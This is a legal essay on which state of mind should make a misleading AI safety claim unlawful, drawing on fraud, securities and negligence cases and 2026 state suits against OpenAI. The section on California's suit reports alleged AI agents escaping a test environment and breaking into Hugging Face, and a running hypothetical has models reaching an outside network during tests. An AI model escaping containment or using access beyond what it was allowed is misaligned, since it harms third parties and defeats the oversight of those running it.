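# Knowledge, Recklessness or Negligence: Which State of Mind Should Make a Misleading AI Safety Claim Unlawful

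## What a misleading safety claim is, and the states of mind behind it

A safety claim is a statement by an AI developer about how dangerous its systems are or how well it controls the danger. Developers make such claims to investors, customers, regulators and the public, in product pages, technical reports, financial filings and interviews. Some prove false or misleading, and several bodies of law may then apply: securities law, the general law of fraud and negligence, consumer protection law and, more recently, statutes on the most capable AI models. These differ on what state of mind makes a developer liable. Under some rules, a developer is liable only if it knew its claim was false or made it despite a serious risk that it was. Under others carelessness is enough, and under a few the developer's beliefs are irrelevant.

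American states began suing over such claims in 2026. Florida sued OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, and its chief executive Sam Altman in June, and Texas sued in October. When California sued in November, at least eight states were already suing OpenAI over the chatbot, according to the Associated Press in *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

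The disputed statements differ in how specific they are. OpenAI and Altman promised in 2023 that a "superalignment team", set up to find ways of controlling AI smarter than humans, would get 20% of the company's computing power over four years; Florida alleges that the work got 1% to 2%, as Fox Business reported in *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. A court can check that promise against records. Texas objects to a much vaguer claim, that ChatGPT is reliable and safe, which it says OpenAI made in its marketing, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas sues OpenAI over ChatGPT safety claims and alleged harm to minors*.

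California's case against OpenAI concerns the testing of unreleased models. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents, programs that carry out tasks on their own, got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI had assured the public of strict control and constant oversight, and that in the preceding weeks it "ignored or missed signs" of an escape. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI told the Associated Press that the suit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. The phrase "ignored or missed" covers two states of mind, because a company can ignore a sign only if it has noticed it. Under some legal standards, whether OpenAI noticed the signs would decide the case.

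### One claim and four speakers

Suppose a developer publishes the claim "Our models are tested in isolated environments under constant monitoring," but in 4 of its 400 internal test runs, a model reached an outside network. One person approved the claim, and that person could have had any of four states of mind.

- The liar read the internal report on the four runs and approved the sentence anyway.
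- The avoider heard that there was a report and declined to read it.
- The motivated believer read the report and, with a launch near, sincerely decided that the four entries were a logging error.
- The careful speaker knew nothing of the four runs and commissioned a sound outside check, which missed the fault.

The sentence and the harm to anyone who trusts it are the same in each case, and only the state of mind and the care behind the sentence vary. The example is also simpler than a real company, where an engineer may write the report while someone in another department writes the sentence. A court then has to decide whose state of mind counts as the company's.

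### The parts of a misstatement claim

The fullest list of what a plaintiff must prove comes from securities fraud cases under Rule 10b-5, the general anti-fraud rule of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). The US Supreme Court set out the list in *Dura Pharmaceuticals v. Broudo* (2005). Mondaq's *Supreme Court Rejects 'Price Inflation' Theory of Pleading and Proving Loss Causation* reproduces what an investor must prove: a material statement or omission, a wrongful state of mind (known as scienter in securities law), a connection with the purchase or sale of a security, reliance, economic loss, and a causal link between the misstatement and the loss.

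That list presupposes that the claim is false. The rule's wording, which Shea quotes in a note on the case, covers both an "untrue statement of material fact" and the omission of a material fact needed to keep the rest from misleading listeners. Omissions matter for safety claims because developers often choose words that are defensible if taken literally. In the example, 396 runs stayed inside, and the developer could argue that its environments are isolated by design. A reader would still take the sentence to mean that nothing got out, so leaving out the four runs makes it misleading.

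In securities law, a fact is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. The developer cannot settle materiality by pointing to a rate of one run in a hundred, because the importance of that rate depends on what the models could do once outside. A stray connection to a server that distributes software updates might not interest anyone, but investors would plainly care about a connection from which a capable agent could attack another company.

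Reliance means that the plaintiff acted on the statement. Few shareholders read a developer's testing policy, but for shares that trade on a developed public market, courts presume that investors rely on a material misrepresentation made to the public, as the U.S. Department of Justice explained in its brief in *Dura*. The defendant may rebut that presumption. The loss requirement is stricter. Justice Breyer wrote for a unanimous court in *Dura* that "a private plaintiff" must prove that the fraud caused an economic loss, and JURIST's *Securities fraud claims ruling [US SC]* (2005) summarises the holding that an inflated price on the day of purchase does not suffice. An investor who overpays and resells before the truth comes out may have lost nothing. A shareholder in the invented developer would have to connect a fall in the share price to the truth about the four runs.

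Besides private investors, customers may sue over what a company told them. The SEC enforces the securities laws, the Federal Trade Commission acts against deceptive business practices, and state attorneys general bring cases under state consumer law. Texas sued under its Deceptive Trade Practices–Consumer Protection Act and wants an injunction and financial penalties, FOX 7 Austin reported. California's complaint also asks for an injunction, along with civil penalties. Reliance and loss matter mainly in private suits because an investor is trying to recover money, while a state seeking these remedies is trying to stop or punish a practice.

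Legal theories differ most in the state of mind they require, and a plaintiff can plead several at once. International Business Times' *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* lists the counts in Florida's complaint: four for deceptive and unfair trade practices, two for negligence, two for product liability, and one each for fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. If the state cannot prove what OpenAI knew, the fraud count will probably fail, but the negligence counts may survive.

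### Knowledge, recklessness, negligence and strict liability

Criminal law has the clearest definitions of these states of mind. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, drafted the *Model Penal Code* as a template for state legislatures. Section 2.02 defines four levels of fault, which the U.S. Supreme Court ranked in *Borden v. United States* (2021) from most to least culpable: purpose, knowledge, recklessness and negligence. A speaker acts with purpose if they aim to deceive. Knowledge is a more useful starting point for false statements, because a developer can publish what it knows to be false without particularly wanting to deceive anyone, perhaps only to avoid an awkward delay.

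Under the Code, a person acts knowingly when they are aware that the relevant circumstance exists. For a misstatement, this means the speaker must be aware that the sentence is untrue or misleading. Awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists also counts as knowledge, which stops people from avoiding liability by not confirming the fact (courts call a closely related idea willful blindness). But there is an exception for a person who "actually believes that it does not exist," and this covers the motivated believer.

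A person acts recklessly if he or she "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk." The disregard must also be a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation. Because the risk must be unjustifiable, taking a sensible risk is not reckless. For example, a developer that finds a dangerous flaw in a released model may have good reason to warn users immediately, before confirming every detail.

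Negligence, in the Code, concerns the same kind of risk, but the person *should* have been aware of it and was not. The Code again requires a gross deviation, this time from the care a reasonable person would take, because it sets rules for criminal punishment. Civil courts generally require less. They treat a speaker as negligent for failing to take the care a reasonable speaker would take to get the statement right, even if the failure is not gross. Most legal claims against AI developers are civil, so this lower threshold is usually the relevant one.

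Under strict liability, a speaker who makes a false statement is liable regardless of what they believed or how careful they were. The Code calls this absolute liability and confines it, broadly, to minor offences known as violations and to statutes in which the legislature plainly meant to impose it.

Under the Code, proof of a more serious state of mind always satisfies a requirement for a less serious one, so the liar is liable under every standard, and each step down only adds people the law can reach. A mistake is a defence only if it rules out the state of mind that the offence requires. The motivated believer's mistake about the logging error rules out knowledge, but it does not rule out negligence if a reasonable person would have checked the logs before trusting that explanation. The Code defines a reasonable belief as one that the person "is not reckless or negligent in holding",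 so a sincere belief can still be unreasonable, as the motivated believer's is. The careful speaker's belief is both sincere and reasonable.

Listeners suffer the same harm whatever the speaker's state of mind, but one reason for the law to consider it is that people may otherwise keep quiet even when their speech is lawful. Justice Kagan gave this reason in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023). Billy Counterman had sent hundreds of Facebook messages to a singer who did not know him, and a jury convicted him under a test that considered only how a reasonable person would take them. The Court held that the First Amendment also required the state to prove that he had consciously disregarded a substantial risk that others would see his messages as threats. Without some such requirement, Kagan reasoned, people may hold back lawful speech because they are unsure what the law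 allows, fear that a court will get it wrong, or worry about the cost of a lawsuit. She accepted that the requirement makes dangerous speech harder to prosecute. She chose this standard, recklessness, because requiring knowledge or purpose would make prosecution harder still for little extra benefit.

*Counterman* does not set the standard for safety claims, because it was a criminal case about threats and courts give commercial statements less constitutional protection. But its reasoning partly applies. A developer with honest but uncertain test results has the same three worries, and if it responds by publishing nothing, outsiders learn less about the risk.

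### Two versions of recklessness

Recklessness falls between knowledge and negligence, and lawyers use the word in two senses. The standard account of the difference is in the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Farmer v. Brennan* (1994). Dee Farmer, a transgender prisoner, said that federal officials had placed her in the general population of a violent penitentiary, where another inmate beat and raped her. The Court had to decide whether officials must have seen the danger or whether it was enough that they should have seen it. Justice Souter wrote that civil law generally calls people reckless if they act in the face of an unjustifiably high risk that is "either known or so obvious that it should be known", while criminal law generally requires that they were aware of the risk.

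The first of these is objective recklessness, which requires only a risk that anyone would have seen. The second is subjective recklessness, which requires that this particular person saw it. The Court chose the subjective version for prison officials, reasoning that the Eighth Amendment forbids cruel and unusual *punishments* and that failing to notice a danger is not a punishment. English criminal law made the same choice in 2003, when the House of Lords abandoned an objective test for reckless damage to property and required that the defendant was aware of the risk.

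Whether the avoider was reckless under the subjective test depends on what he suspected. If a colleague told him that the report was about models getting onto an outside network, he saw the risk and published anyway. If he heard only that another weekly report had arrived, he may have seen no particular risk. The motivated believer is harder to classify. If he thought a logging error was likely but a real escape remained a serious possibility, he consciously disregarded a risk and is reckless under both tests. If he talked himself out of all doubt, he has a defence under the subjective test, however convenient his conclusion was. Under the objective test, he has a defence only if the danger was not obvious, which is hard to argue after four recorded connections to an outside network in a system meant to be isolated.

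The gap between the subjective and objective tests is narrower in practice than on paper. The Supreme Court added in *Farmer* that a judge or jury may infer that an official knew of a risk from the fact that it was obvious. An official who persuades them that he was unaware of even an obvious risk is still not liable. Obviousness is therefore only evidence of recklessness under the subjective test, whereas it is enough to establish recklessness under the objective one. The subjective test also gives people who want to avoid liability a reason not to notice risks.

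### The speaker on whom the choice turns

The liar is easy to condemn, and so is the avoider once it is clear that he suspected what the report contained. Hardly anyone would want to punish the careful speaker, who did what a conscientious developer should and was unlucky. If these were the only speakers, a rule against knowing falsehood, extended to deliberate ignorance, would be enough in nearly every case, and the choice between recklessness and negligence would matter much less.

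The motivated believer is harder to classify. He sincerely believes the claim, but would not believe it, or would believe it less firmly, if he had no stake in its being true. He did not lie, and he could honestly defend his belief under cross-examination. Yet he had the contrary evidence and explained it away when doing so most benefited his employer. He is not liable under a knowledge standard but very probably is under a negligence standard. Whether he is liable under a recklessness standard depends on which version a court applies and how much doubt he had left.

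Courts also have to be able to apply a standard that separates the motivated believer from the careful speaker. Both will testify, truthfully, that they believed the sentence, so the court has to look at what each did before publication. That is easy in the invented example, because the careful speaker commissioned an outside check and the motivated believer tested nothing. Small changes to the facts would make the two harder to distinguish. The motivated believer might have asked an engineer, who glanced at the log and agreed that it looked like an error. The careful speaker might have picked a reviewer with a reputation for not finding much. When the kind of risk is new, there may also be no settled practice for judging how much checking was enough.

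A liar who is sued has every reason to claim that he too mistook the four entries for a logging error, and this claim is more useful to him if the law readily excuses sincere but self-serving beliefs. But if the law readily condemns such beliefs, a court is more likely to mistake an honest judgement about an unfamiliar system for a self-serving one.

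## Fraud: liability for what the speaker knew or recklessly ignored

### The tramway prospectus

The leading English case on fraud is *Derry v Peek* (1889). An 1882 Act let a company build tramways in Plymouth and Devonport and run the carriages on animal power or, if the Board of Trade consented, on steam. In February 1883 the directors issued a prospectus saying the company had "the right to use steam or mechanical motive power, instead of horses". Sir Henry Peek bought shares. The Board of Trade then refused its consent except on parts of the line, and the company went into liquidation. Peek sued five directors for deceit, the civil claim for fraud, and lost in the House of Lords.

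The prospectus was inaccurate because the company had no right to use steam until the Board of Trade consented. But each director testified that he had believed the prospectus. One of them, Wilde, was a barrister who also sat on the board of a London tramway company. He knew that the company needed consent, but took it for granted because the Board of Trade had already seen the plans for steam without objecting. Another, Moore, relied on the company's solicitors, who had said that everything was in order. The trial judge watched the directors give evidence and believed them.

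The Court of Appeal held them liable anyway, finding that they had no reasonable basis for their belief. The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed that decision. Lord Herschell, who wrote the main opinion, said that a plaintiff proves fraud by showing that the defendant made a false statement knowing it was false, without believing it was true, or "recklessly, careless whether it be true or false". He thought the third case was only an example of the second, since nobody who is indifferent to the truth of a statement really believes it. The test is therefore whether the speaker honestly believed what he said. Motive is irrelevant, so a director who knowingly publishes a falsehood commits fraud even if he wishes the investors well.

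"Recklessly" has a narrow meaning here. The directors' counsel, Sir Horace Davey, distinguished between carelessness that leads someone to say something untrue and not caring whether it is untrue. Only the second is fraud. Under the Model Penal Code, by contrast, a person can be reckless even if he believes a statement is probably true, if he sees a serious risk that it is not. Herschell did not say how firm an honest belief must be. He would hold liable a speaker who knows he doesn't know whether a statement is true, and excuse one who believes it. A developer that thinks an escape is unlikely but possible, and then publishes an unqualified assurance, falls somewhere between the two.

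### Unreasonable belief as evidence

Herschell thought that some earlier judges had confused the evidence of fraud with fraud itself. A court does not have to accept a defendant's word that he believed something. It can look at his grounds for the belief and at what he could easily have found out. If the grounds were so poor that nobody in his position would have been convinced, the court may conclude that he was not convinced either, and he is then liable because he lacked the belief he claimed. If the court decides that he did hold the belief, he wins, however bad his reasons were. Lord Bramwell, who agreed with the result, defended this rule by arguing that believing something without reasonable grounds is at most "mental culpability", not moral culpability.

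Herschell applied this test to the directors by asking whether a reasonable man with their knowledge might have believed what they said, and concluded that such a man might. Parliament had authorised steam after the Board of Trade had seen the plans, and a General Hutchinson, who knew the terms of the Act, had made the same mistake in a report to the Board.

This method depends on judges knowing roughly what people in the defendant's position would believe. Herschell said that courts could apply only the standard that "our own experience of the ways of men" had taught them. That experience is a fair guide to how businessmen regard an official consent, but it is less helpful when an engineer testifies that four connections to an outside network looked like a logging error. A judge who knows little about such systems may find a weak explanation believable, which makes it harder to infer dishonesty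 from unreasonableness. The honest-belief test therefore probably gives more protection to a speaker with poor reasons when the technology is newer.

The judges also knew that all the directors except Wilde had taken money from the company's promoters and so had a stake in its success. Bramwell's one doubt was that their safety from loss might have made them less careful in judging whether their statements were true. Herschell was inclined to scrutinise them severely for the same reason, but he noticed that Wilde, who had taken nothing, had agreed to the same statement. That comparison helps the other directors only a little, because Wilde was also on the board of a company trying to sell its shares. The payments mattered only as a reason to suspect that the directors were lying. Once the judges accepted that the directors believed what they said, it made no difference whether the money had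 influenced that belief.

Some lawyers have doubted that the belief was real. *Conscious Error Without Fraud*, a section of a contracts treatise reproduced online by Chest of Books, calls it "incredible" that all the directors thought they already had the right to use steam, rather than confidently expecting to get it. The treatise says only Bramwell faced this difficulty. He accepted that the directors knew the true position and therefore knew that their words were untrue, but he argued that a person may know a fact without having it in mind when he speaks. On that view, a manager who read a bad test result in March could defend a false assurance in May by saying that he did not have the result in mind when he gave it.

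The rule does not protect speakers who avoid the facts. Herschell said that a speaker who had "shut his eyes to the facts, or purposely abstained from inquiring into them" would be just as fraudulent as a liar.

He reached his conclusion reluctantly. He wrote that people who ask the public for money ought to make sure their prospectus is accurate, and that there was much to be said for making this kind of carelessness unlawful, but that doing so was a job for the legislature. Parliament did it for company prospectuses in 1890. *Derry* remains the foundational English authority on the general claim of deceit, according to LawTeacher's *Derry v Peek* (updated March 2026).

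### Securities fraud and the rejection of negligence

American investors usually sue for fraud under Rule 10b-5, and the leading decision on the state of mind they must prove is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Ernst & Ernst v. Hochfelder* (1976). Leston Nay, the president of a small Chicago brokerage, had persuaded customers to put money into high-yield "escrow" accounts that did not exist, and kept the money himself. The scheme ran for more than twenty years and came to light in 1968, when Nay killed himself and left a note describing it. The customers sued the brokerage's auditors, Ernst & Ernst. Nay had forbidden anyone else to open his mail, and the customers argued that a proper audit would have uncovered this rule and then the fraud. They accused the auditors of "inexcusable negligence" but expressly not of dishonesty.

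The Court ruled six to two for the auditors. Justice Powell began with the text of the statute that authorises Rule 10b-5, which forbids any "manipulative or deceptive device or contrivance". He reasoned that these words describe scheming and that nobody would use them for a careless audit. The SEC had argued that investors lose the same amount whether someone misleads them deliberately or negligently. Powell answered that this reasoning would also make a wholly blameless person liable, since the loss would still be the same.

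He also compared the provision with others that Congress wrote in 1933 and 1934. Some make people liable for failing to take reasonable care, one gives a complete defence to anyone who acted in good faith, and one makes a company liable for its registration statement regardless of fault. Congress had chosen a standard for each and attached procedural limits to the claims that require only negligence. If investors could sue for negligence under Rule 10b-5, they could avoid those limits.

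*Hochfelder* is therefore mostly a decision about what Congress wrote in 1934. It gives little guidance on which standard would work best, and a legislature writing a new law on AI safety claims could choose a different one. In *Aaron v. SEC* (1980), the U.S. Supreme Court held that the SEC, too, must prove scienter when it sues under Rule 10b-5, although the SEC can bring some other charges by proving only negligence.

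### The "extreme departure" test

Powell left open whether recklessness could be enough. Most lower courts have decided that it can. In *Sundstrand Corporation v. Sun Chemical Corporation*, Cummings (1977), writing for the federal appeals court in Chicago, gave a widely used definition, which he took from a trial court in Oklahoma. It requires more than even inexcusable negligence. A reckless omission is "an extreme departure from the standards of ordinary care" that creates a danger of misleading buyers or sellers, and the defendant must have known of that danger or it must have been "so obvious that the actor must have been aware of it".

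The facts of the case resemble the motivated believer's situation. In late 1968 Standard Kollsman Industries was discussing a merger with Sundstrand. Henry Meers was a director of Standard Kollsman and its merger broker, and his firm would earn $150,000 if the merger went through. He agreed with Sundstrand's president that forecast earnings of $1.16 a share for 1968 were reasonable. But another director, James Burke, had challenged the company's accounting months earlier, supported by a report from outside accountants. The board had discussed the matter at 25 or more meetings, but Meers did not tell Sundstrand about it. Standard Kollsman lost 15 cents a share that year.

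Meers denied that he had seen any danger of misleading Sundstrand. He said that a meeting between the company and the SEC in August 1968 had settled his doubts about the accounts. Cummings rejected that explanation because the meeting had not dealt with the 1968 accounts, and the monthly reports continued to show growing costs that the company had not yet charged against its earnings. Meers had asked about those costs at every board meeting. Cummings held that the danger was so obvious that Meers could be liable even if he had never recognized it.

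This test is objective, but it has a subjective exception. Cummings wrote that recklessness requires something worse than "white heart/empty head" good faith, and that Meers would not have been liable if he had genuinely forgotten about the reports. Meers lost that defence because, at a board meeting on 2 January 1969, Burke asked whether anyone had told Sundstrand about the reports, and the company's president said no in front of Meers. Cummings concluded that from then on Meers must have consciously decided to keep quiet.

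Cummings needed to find only that a buyer would obviously want to know about a serious dispute over the figures, not that Meers knew the accounts were wrong. Meers may sincerely have thought, as most of the board did, that Burke was mistaken. The same reasoning applies to safety claims. A developer may honestly believe that four recorded escapes were a logging error and still be reckless if it says "isolated environments" without mentioning them, because that belief does not settle whether readers would want to know about the log entries.

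This comparison is limited because Meers owed Sundstrand a special duty to disclose, which arose partly from his firm's past work as its banker. A developer has no general duty to tell investors about every test. Rule 10b-5 covers an omission only if it makes the developer's statements misleading, so the developer could avoid liability for omissions by saying less.

In an earlier case, *Bailey v. Meister Brau* (1976), the same court had treated self-interested belief more harshly. It held a company liable after the company, "blinded by conflict of interest," had "wantonly ignored" readily available evidence that a proposed acquisition was unfair. The conflict of interest explained how the company had missed the evidence but did not excuse the company, whereas the directors' stake in *Derry* was only a reason to doubt their honesty.

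### Willful blindness

Some statutes require knowledge, so recklessness is not enough, but someone who deliberately avoided learning the truth may still be liable under the doctrine of willful blindness. The modern test for willful blindness comes from *Global-Tech Appliances, Inc. v. SEB S. A.* (2011), a U.S. Supreme Court patent case about deep fryers. Pentalpha, a Hong Kong manufacturer, needed a fryer to sell to an American company. It bought one made by the French firm SEB and copied everything except the cosmetic features. The fryer carried no U.S. patent markings because Pentalpha had bought it in Hong Kong. Pentalpha then hired a lawyer to check whether its design infringed any patents, but did not tell him that it had copied SEB's. The lawyer missed SEB's patent and cleared the design.

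Pentalpha argued that it had not known about the patent. Justice Alito, writing for eight of the nine justices, held that a defendant can be treated as if it had known a fact only if it believed there was a high probability that the fact existed and took deliberate actions to avoid learning of it. Pentalpha met both requirements. It copied the fryer because it thought the technology was valuable, which made a patent likely, and it withheld from its lawyer the one detail that would have led him to the patent. The traditional reason for the doctrine is that people who behave like this are as culpable as people who know. The lower court had found it sufficient that Pentalpha deliberately disregarded a known risk of a patent, but Alito held that this was not enough.

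Developers often support safety claims by pointing to outside reviewers. *Global-Tech* suggests that an outside review protects a developer only if the reviewer gets the relevant facts. A company that expects problems in its network logs and hires a reviewer on terms that exclude those logs has done roughly what Pentalpha did. The careful speaker's outside check is different because he did not know about the four runs and withheld nothing.

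The requirement of deliberate action could let some people who avoid learning the truth escape liability. An executive who tells staff to stop sending her test reports has clearly acted, but if she only leaves a report unopened in her inbox, her lawyer could argue that this failure to act is not enough, even if she suspected what the report said. Herschell's version in *Derry* is broader on this point, since it covers anyone who purposely abstains from inquiring. Both versions require more than a lack of curiosity, so an executive who never wondered about the report is at worst negligent.

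### Whose knowledge counts in a company

The discussion so far has assumed that the speaker is a single person. At the hypothetical developer, the evaluation team may know about the four runs while the communications director who approves the sentence has never heard of them. The team has said nothing false in public, and the director honestly believes what she published.

*Sundstrand* did not resolve this problem, because the company accepted that it was liable if its officers were. But the facts show how much can depend on who in a company receives bad news, and when. On 27 January 1969, Standard Kollsman's auditors completed a memorandum warning of write-offs of at least $3 million. A subsidiary's controller received it on 31 January and the company's treasurer on 3 February. Sundstrand paid for most of the shares on 6 February. The trial judge found that the president must also have known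 by then, although the memorandum did not affect the damages.

American courts disagree about whose knowledge counts as a company's. The federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi took a narrow approach in *Southland Securities v. INSpire Insurance Solutions* (2004). The court considers the knowledge of the officials who made the statement, ordered or approved it, or supplied information or wording for it, and it does not combine the knowledge of employees who had nothing to do with it. This protects a company from a fraud finding when no individual was dishonest. It also gives the company a reason to keep bad results away from anyone who works on public statements. But if an evaluation manager gives the communications team a summary she knows is misleading, her knowledge still counts because she supplied information for the statement.

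In *In re Omnicare* (2014), the federal appeals court in Cincinnati counted the states of mind of a wider group. It included the people who prepared, reviewed or approved the statement, as well as directors and senior managers who recklessly disregarded or tolerated the falsehood after the statement was published. Under this rule, a company gains less by leaving a senior head of safety out of the drafting, because her state of mind counts if she reads the published claim and lets it stand. The company still has a reason to let junior staff keep bad results from reaching senior managers.

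At the other extreme, a court could combine what all of a company's employees know. A federal appeals court approved this in 1987 when it upheld the Bank of New England's criminal conviction for failing to report large cash transactions, but courts have mostly refused to do it in securities fraud cases. Under this approach, a developer would gain nothing by keeping results from its executives, since the evaluators' knowledge would count anyway. But it could still reduce its risk of liability by running fewer tests or writing less down. It could also be liable for fraud because two honest departments didn't share information, which is closer to negligence.

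Other courts have focused on what an investor must show at the start of a case, before seeing any internal documents. In a 2008 decision involving the telecoms company Tellabs, Judge Richard Posner imagined General Motors announcing that it had sold a million SUVs in a year when it had sold none. He reasoned that an investor would not need to name the guilty executive, because someone senior must have known. This reasoning helps investors challenge a dramatic falsehood, such as a claim about a safety team that never existed. It helps them much less with 4 runs out of 400, which could easily have escaped senior attention.

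Willful blindness limits how far a company can exploit the narrower approaches. An executive who expects bad results and orders the evaluation team not to report them has probably met both parts of the *Global-Tech* test. But information can fail to reach executives even without such an order. If engineers have learned that bad news before a launch harms their careers, they may soften their reports, and the executives may never suspect that anything is missing. Fraud law doesn't handle that situation well unless a court is willing to pool what different employees know.

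### How suits over AI claims have fared

Investors are bringing more fraud suits over statements about AI. Legal 500's *When AI Hype Meets The Courtroom* (2026) compares three tallies of AI-related securities class actions, in which one investor sues on behalf of many.

| Counted by | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Cornerstone Research | 16 | 15 by midyear |
| NERA Economic Consulting | 17 | 18 by midyear |
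| The D&O Diary | 16 | 24 through September |

Cornerstone counted only 7 AI cases in 2023 and 15 in 2024. In 2025, AI cases made up about 8% of filings but 57% of the investor losses that Cornerstone measures, because several defendants were large companies whose shares had fallen sharply. The measure reflects falls in market value, whether or not anyone committed fraud.

Many of the suits fail early. A 1995 statute requires an investor's complaint to set out specific facts that make scienter at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. In August 2026 a New York federal judge dismissed claims that TELUS International had exaggerated its AI capabilities. The judge found that the company did have such capabilities and that the investors had not identified a specific false claim about a product, which are findings about falsity rather than scienter.

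In March 2026 a court dismissed the fraud claims against C3.ai, a software company, but kept a narrow claim about the paperwork for its initial public offering. Congress made companies liable for false registration statements regardless of fault, so such a claim can continue even when investors cannot prove what anyone knew.

The suit against GitLab, another software company, shows how complaints can blur the standards. According to a Mondaq review of suits filed in 2024, the investors alleged that GitLab promoted its AI features when it "knew or should have known" that demand for them was weak. Only "knew" clearly describes fraud, since a person who should have known may only have been negligent. The case was dismissed in full in January 2026.

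It is too early to say whether AI suits do better or worse than other securities suits. Mondaq's review reported that, on the trend from 2020 to 2023, AI cases were 30% to 50% less likely than other securities class actions to end on a motion to dismiss. Courts have since dismissed several AI cases, and Legal 500 warns that too few cases have finished for either pattern to be a reliable guide. Settlements are rare, but in April 2026 Evolv Technologies, which sells AI-powered weapons detectors, sought approval to pay $15 million to investors who said it had overstated how well the detectors worked.

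These suits are mostly about capability and money. Investors allege that a company had less AI than it claimed, or that its AI earned less or cost more than it led them to expect. Innodata's investors, for example, alleged that it marketed itself as an AI company without having developed any AI technology. Even Evolv's case, which concerns a security product, is about whether the product works, not whether the AI is dangerous.

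Fraud is probably easier to prove for a capability claim than for a safety claim. A company usually knows whether it has built the product it advertises. It may not know how often a model will escape from a test environment, and honest experts may disagree about what a few incidents mean. Its share price may also not react to a false safety claim until something goes wrong. The state suits against OpenAI concern safety but rely heavily on other kinds of law.

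Public enforcement of the fraud rules may also be weakening. According to Legal 500, Bloomberg Law reports that the SEC under its chairman, Paul Atkins, has stepped back from cases about exaggerated AI claims. If so, enforcement depends more on private investors, who must prove reliance and loss as well as scienter.

### What the fraud standard protects and what it misses

One reason to require dishonesty is that a finding of fraud is severe. It marks a person as dishonest, and Bramwell was glad to clear five men "of good character and conduct" of the charge. It can also be very expensive. Davey told the House of Lords that a person who commits fraud must bear all the consequences of the deception, whereas one who breaks a contract must make good his words. The trial judge in *Sundstrand* awarded more than $6 million. Cummings cut this to $334,785 plus interest because Sundstrand had bought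 most of the shares on mistaken legal advice, but a defendant cannot count on such a reduction.

Bramwell also worried that if directors were liable for honest mistakes, respectable people would refuse to promote companies and worse people would replace them. An AI developer facing the same liability might similarly assign its safety statements to lawyers who publish as little as possible. When the evidence is thin, the main advantage of the fraud standard is that it reduces the danger of silence Justice Kagan described in *Counterman*, because it protects sincere assessments of new risks.

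But Bramwell described the public as at the mercy of promoters who were "sometimes dishonest, sometimes over sanguine", and his rule covers only the dishonest ones. An over-sanguine promoter can do as much damage as a liar, and may be more persuasive because he believes what he says. If sincerity is a complete defence, fraud law gives a company no reason to correct an executive whose optimism is good for business, and the company may even prefer to have that executive make its public statements.

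The liar is liable in both England and America. The avoider is liable for deceit if he chose not to read the report because of what it might contain. An American plaintiff could hold him liable by proving willful blindness or, more easily if the danger was obvious, recklessness. If he had no particular reason to suspect the report, he will probably escape liability on both grounds.

The motivated believer would win under *Derry* if the court accepted that he really thought the four entries were a logging error. His stake in the launch and his failure to test the theory would count against him only as evidence that he was lying about his belief. He is more likely to lose under *Sundstrand*. He had read the report and was about to tell investors that the environments were isolated, and a court could find that leaving out four recorded escapes was an extreme departure from ordinary care, whatever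 he thought had caused them. His best argument would be that engineers see false entries in logs all the time and that nobody would have thought these worth mentioning. Its success would depend on what other developers do with such entries, and for new kinds of tests there may be little practice to compare.

The careful speaker is not liable under any version of fraud, because he believed the sentence, had good grounds for it, and knew of no danger to disclose. He may still be sued, because investors who see the share price fall cannot tell from outside which of the four speakers approved the sentence.

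## Negligence: liability for claims made without reasonable care

Under a negligence standard, a court judges whether the speaker took reasonable care, so the motivated believer's sincerity no longer protects him. Judges have been wary of applying this standard to words because a careless statement can harm far more people than a careless driver can. They have usually accepted it only with limits on who may sue.

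### Careless statements that cost people money

The American Law Institute, which drafted the Model Penal Code, also publishes the Restatements, summaries of judge-made law that courts often adopt. Section 552 of the *Restatement (Second) of Torts* contains the usual American rule on negligent misrepresentation. *Negligent Misrepresentation*, a text on Arizona law, reproduces its first part, under which a plaintiff must prove that:

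- the speaker supplied false information in the course of business, or in another transaction in which the speaker had a financial interest;
- the information was for the guidance of others in their business transactions;
- the speaker failed to use reasonable care or competence in obtaining or communicating it; and
- the plaintiff justifiably relied on it and lost money as a result.

The second requirement excludes many listeners. In *Allen v. Steele* (2011), the Colorado Supreme Court held that people who had consulted a lawyer about a possible lawsuit could not sue over what the lawyer told them, because the consultation did not guide them in a business transaction. Someone who uses a chatbot at home after reading that it is safe would probably fail this requirement too, but a hospital deciding whether to license the model would meet it.

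Section 552 then limits liability to the person or "limited group" whom the speaker means to guide or knows the recipient means to guide. The loss must also come from the transaction the speaker had in mind or one much like it. A Massachusetts opinion by Greaney, in *Economic Harm*, a chapter of an online casebook, shows the effect. Nycal bought shares in Gulf Resources in 1991, allegedly relying on an auditors' report, and Gulf's bankruptcy two years later made the shares worthless. The auditors won because they had not known of Nycal or the planned sale when they finished the report. By the same reasoning, a developer that sends a safety report to a particular bank owes a duty of care to that bank, but probably not to a stranger who finds the report online.

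An exception makes speakers with a public duty to provide information liable to everyone the duty is meant to protect. A developer that publishes safety information because a statute requires it might qualify. But the loss must arise in a transaction the duty was meant to protect, and laws about catastrophic AI risks are mainly meant to prevent disasters rather than bad purchases.

### Cardozo and the indeterminate class

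The best-known argument for limiting who may sue comes from Cardozo (1931), in *Ultramares Corp. v. Touche*, a decision of New York's highest court. The accountants Touche, Niven & Co. had certified a balance sheet showing that Fred Stern & Co., a rubber importer, was worth about $1.07 million, when it was actually insolvent. A Stern employee had entered $706,843 of fictitious sales in the ledger, and a junior accountant included them in the total without checking them. The auditors supplied 32 certified copies, knowing that Stern would show them to lenders and others, but not which ones. Ultramares lent Stern money relying on one of the copies, and a jury awarded it $187,576 for its losses.

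Cardozo agreed that the jury could find the audit negligent, but he held that the auditors owed a duty of care only to their client. Otherwise a "thoughtless slip or blunder" might expose them to liability "in an indeterminate amount for an indeterminate time to an indeterminate class." He contrasted an earlier case in which a seller of beans had asked public weighers to certify the weight and give the buyer a copy. The weighers were liable to the buyer because the purpose of the job was to inform him. Section 552 falls between these two cases, since the speaker need not know each listener's name but must have a limited group in mind.

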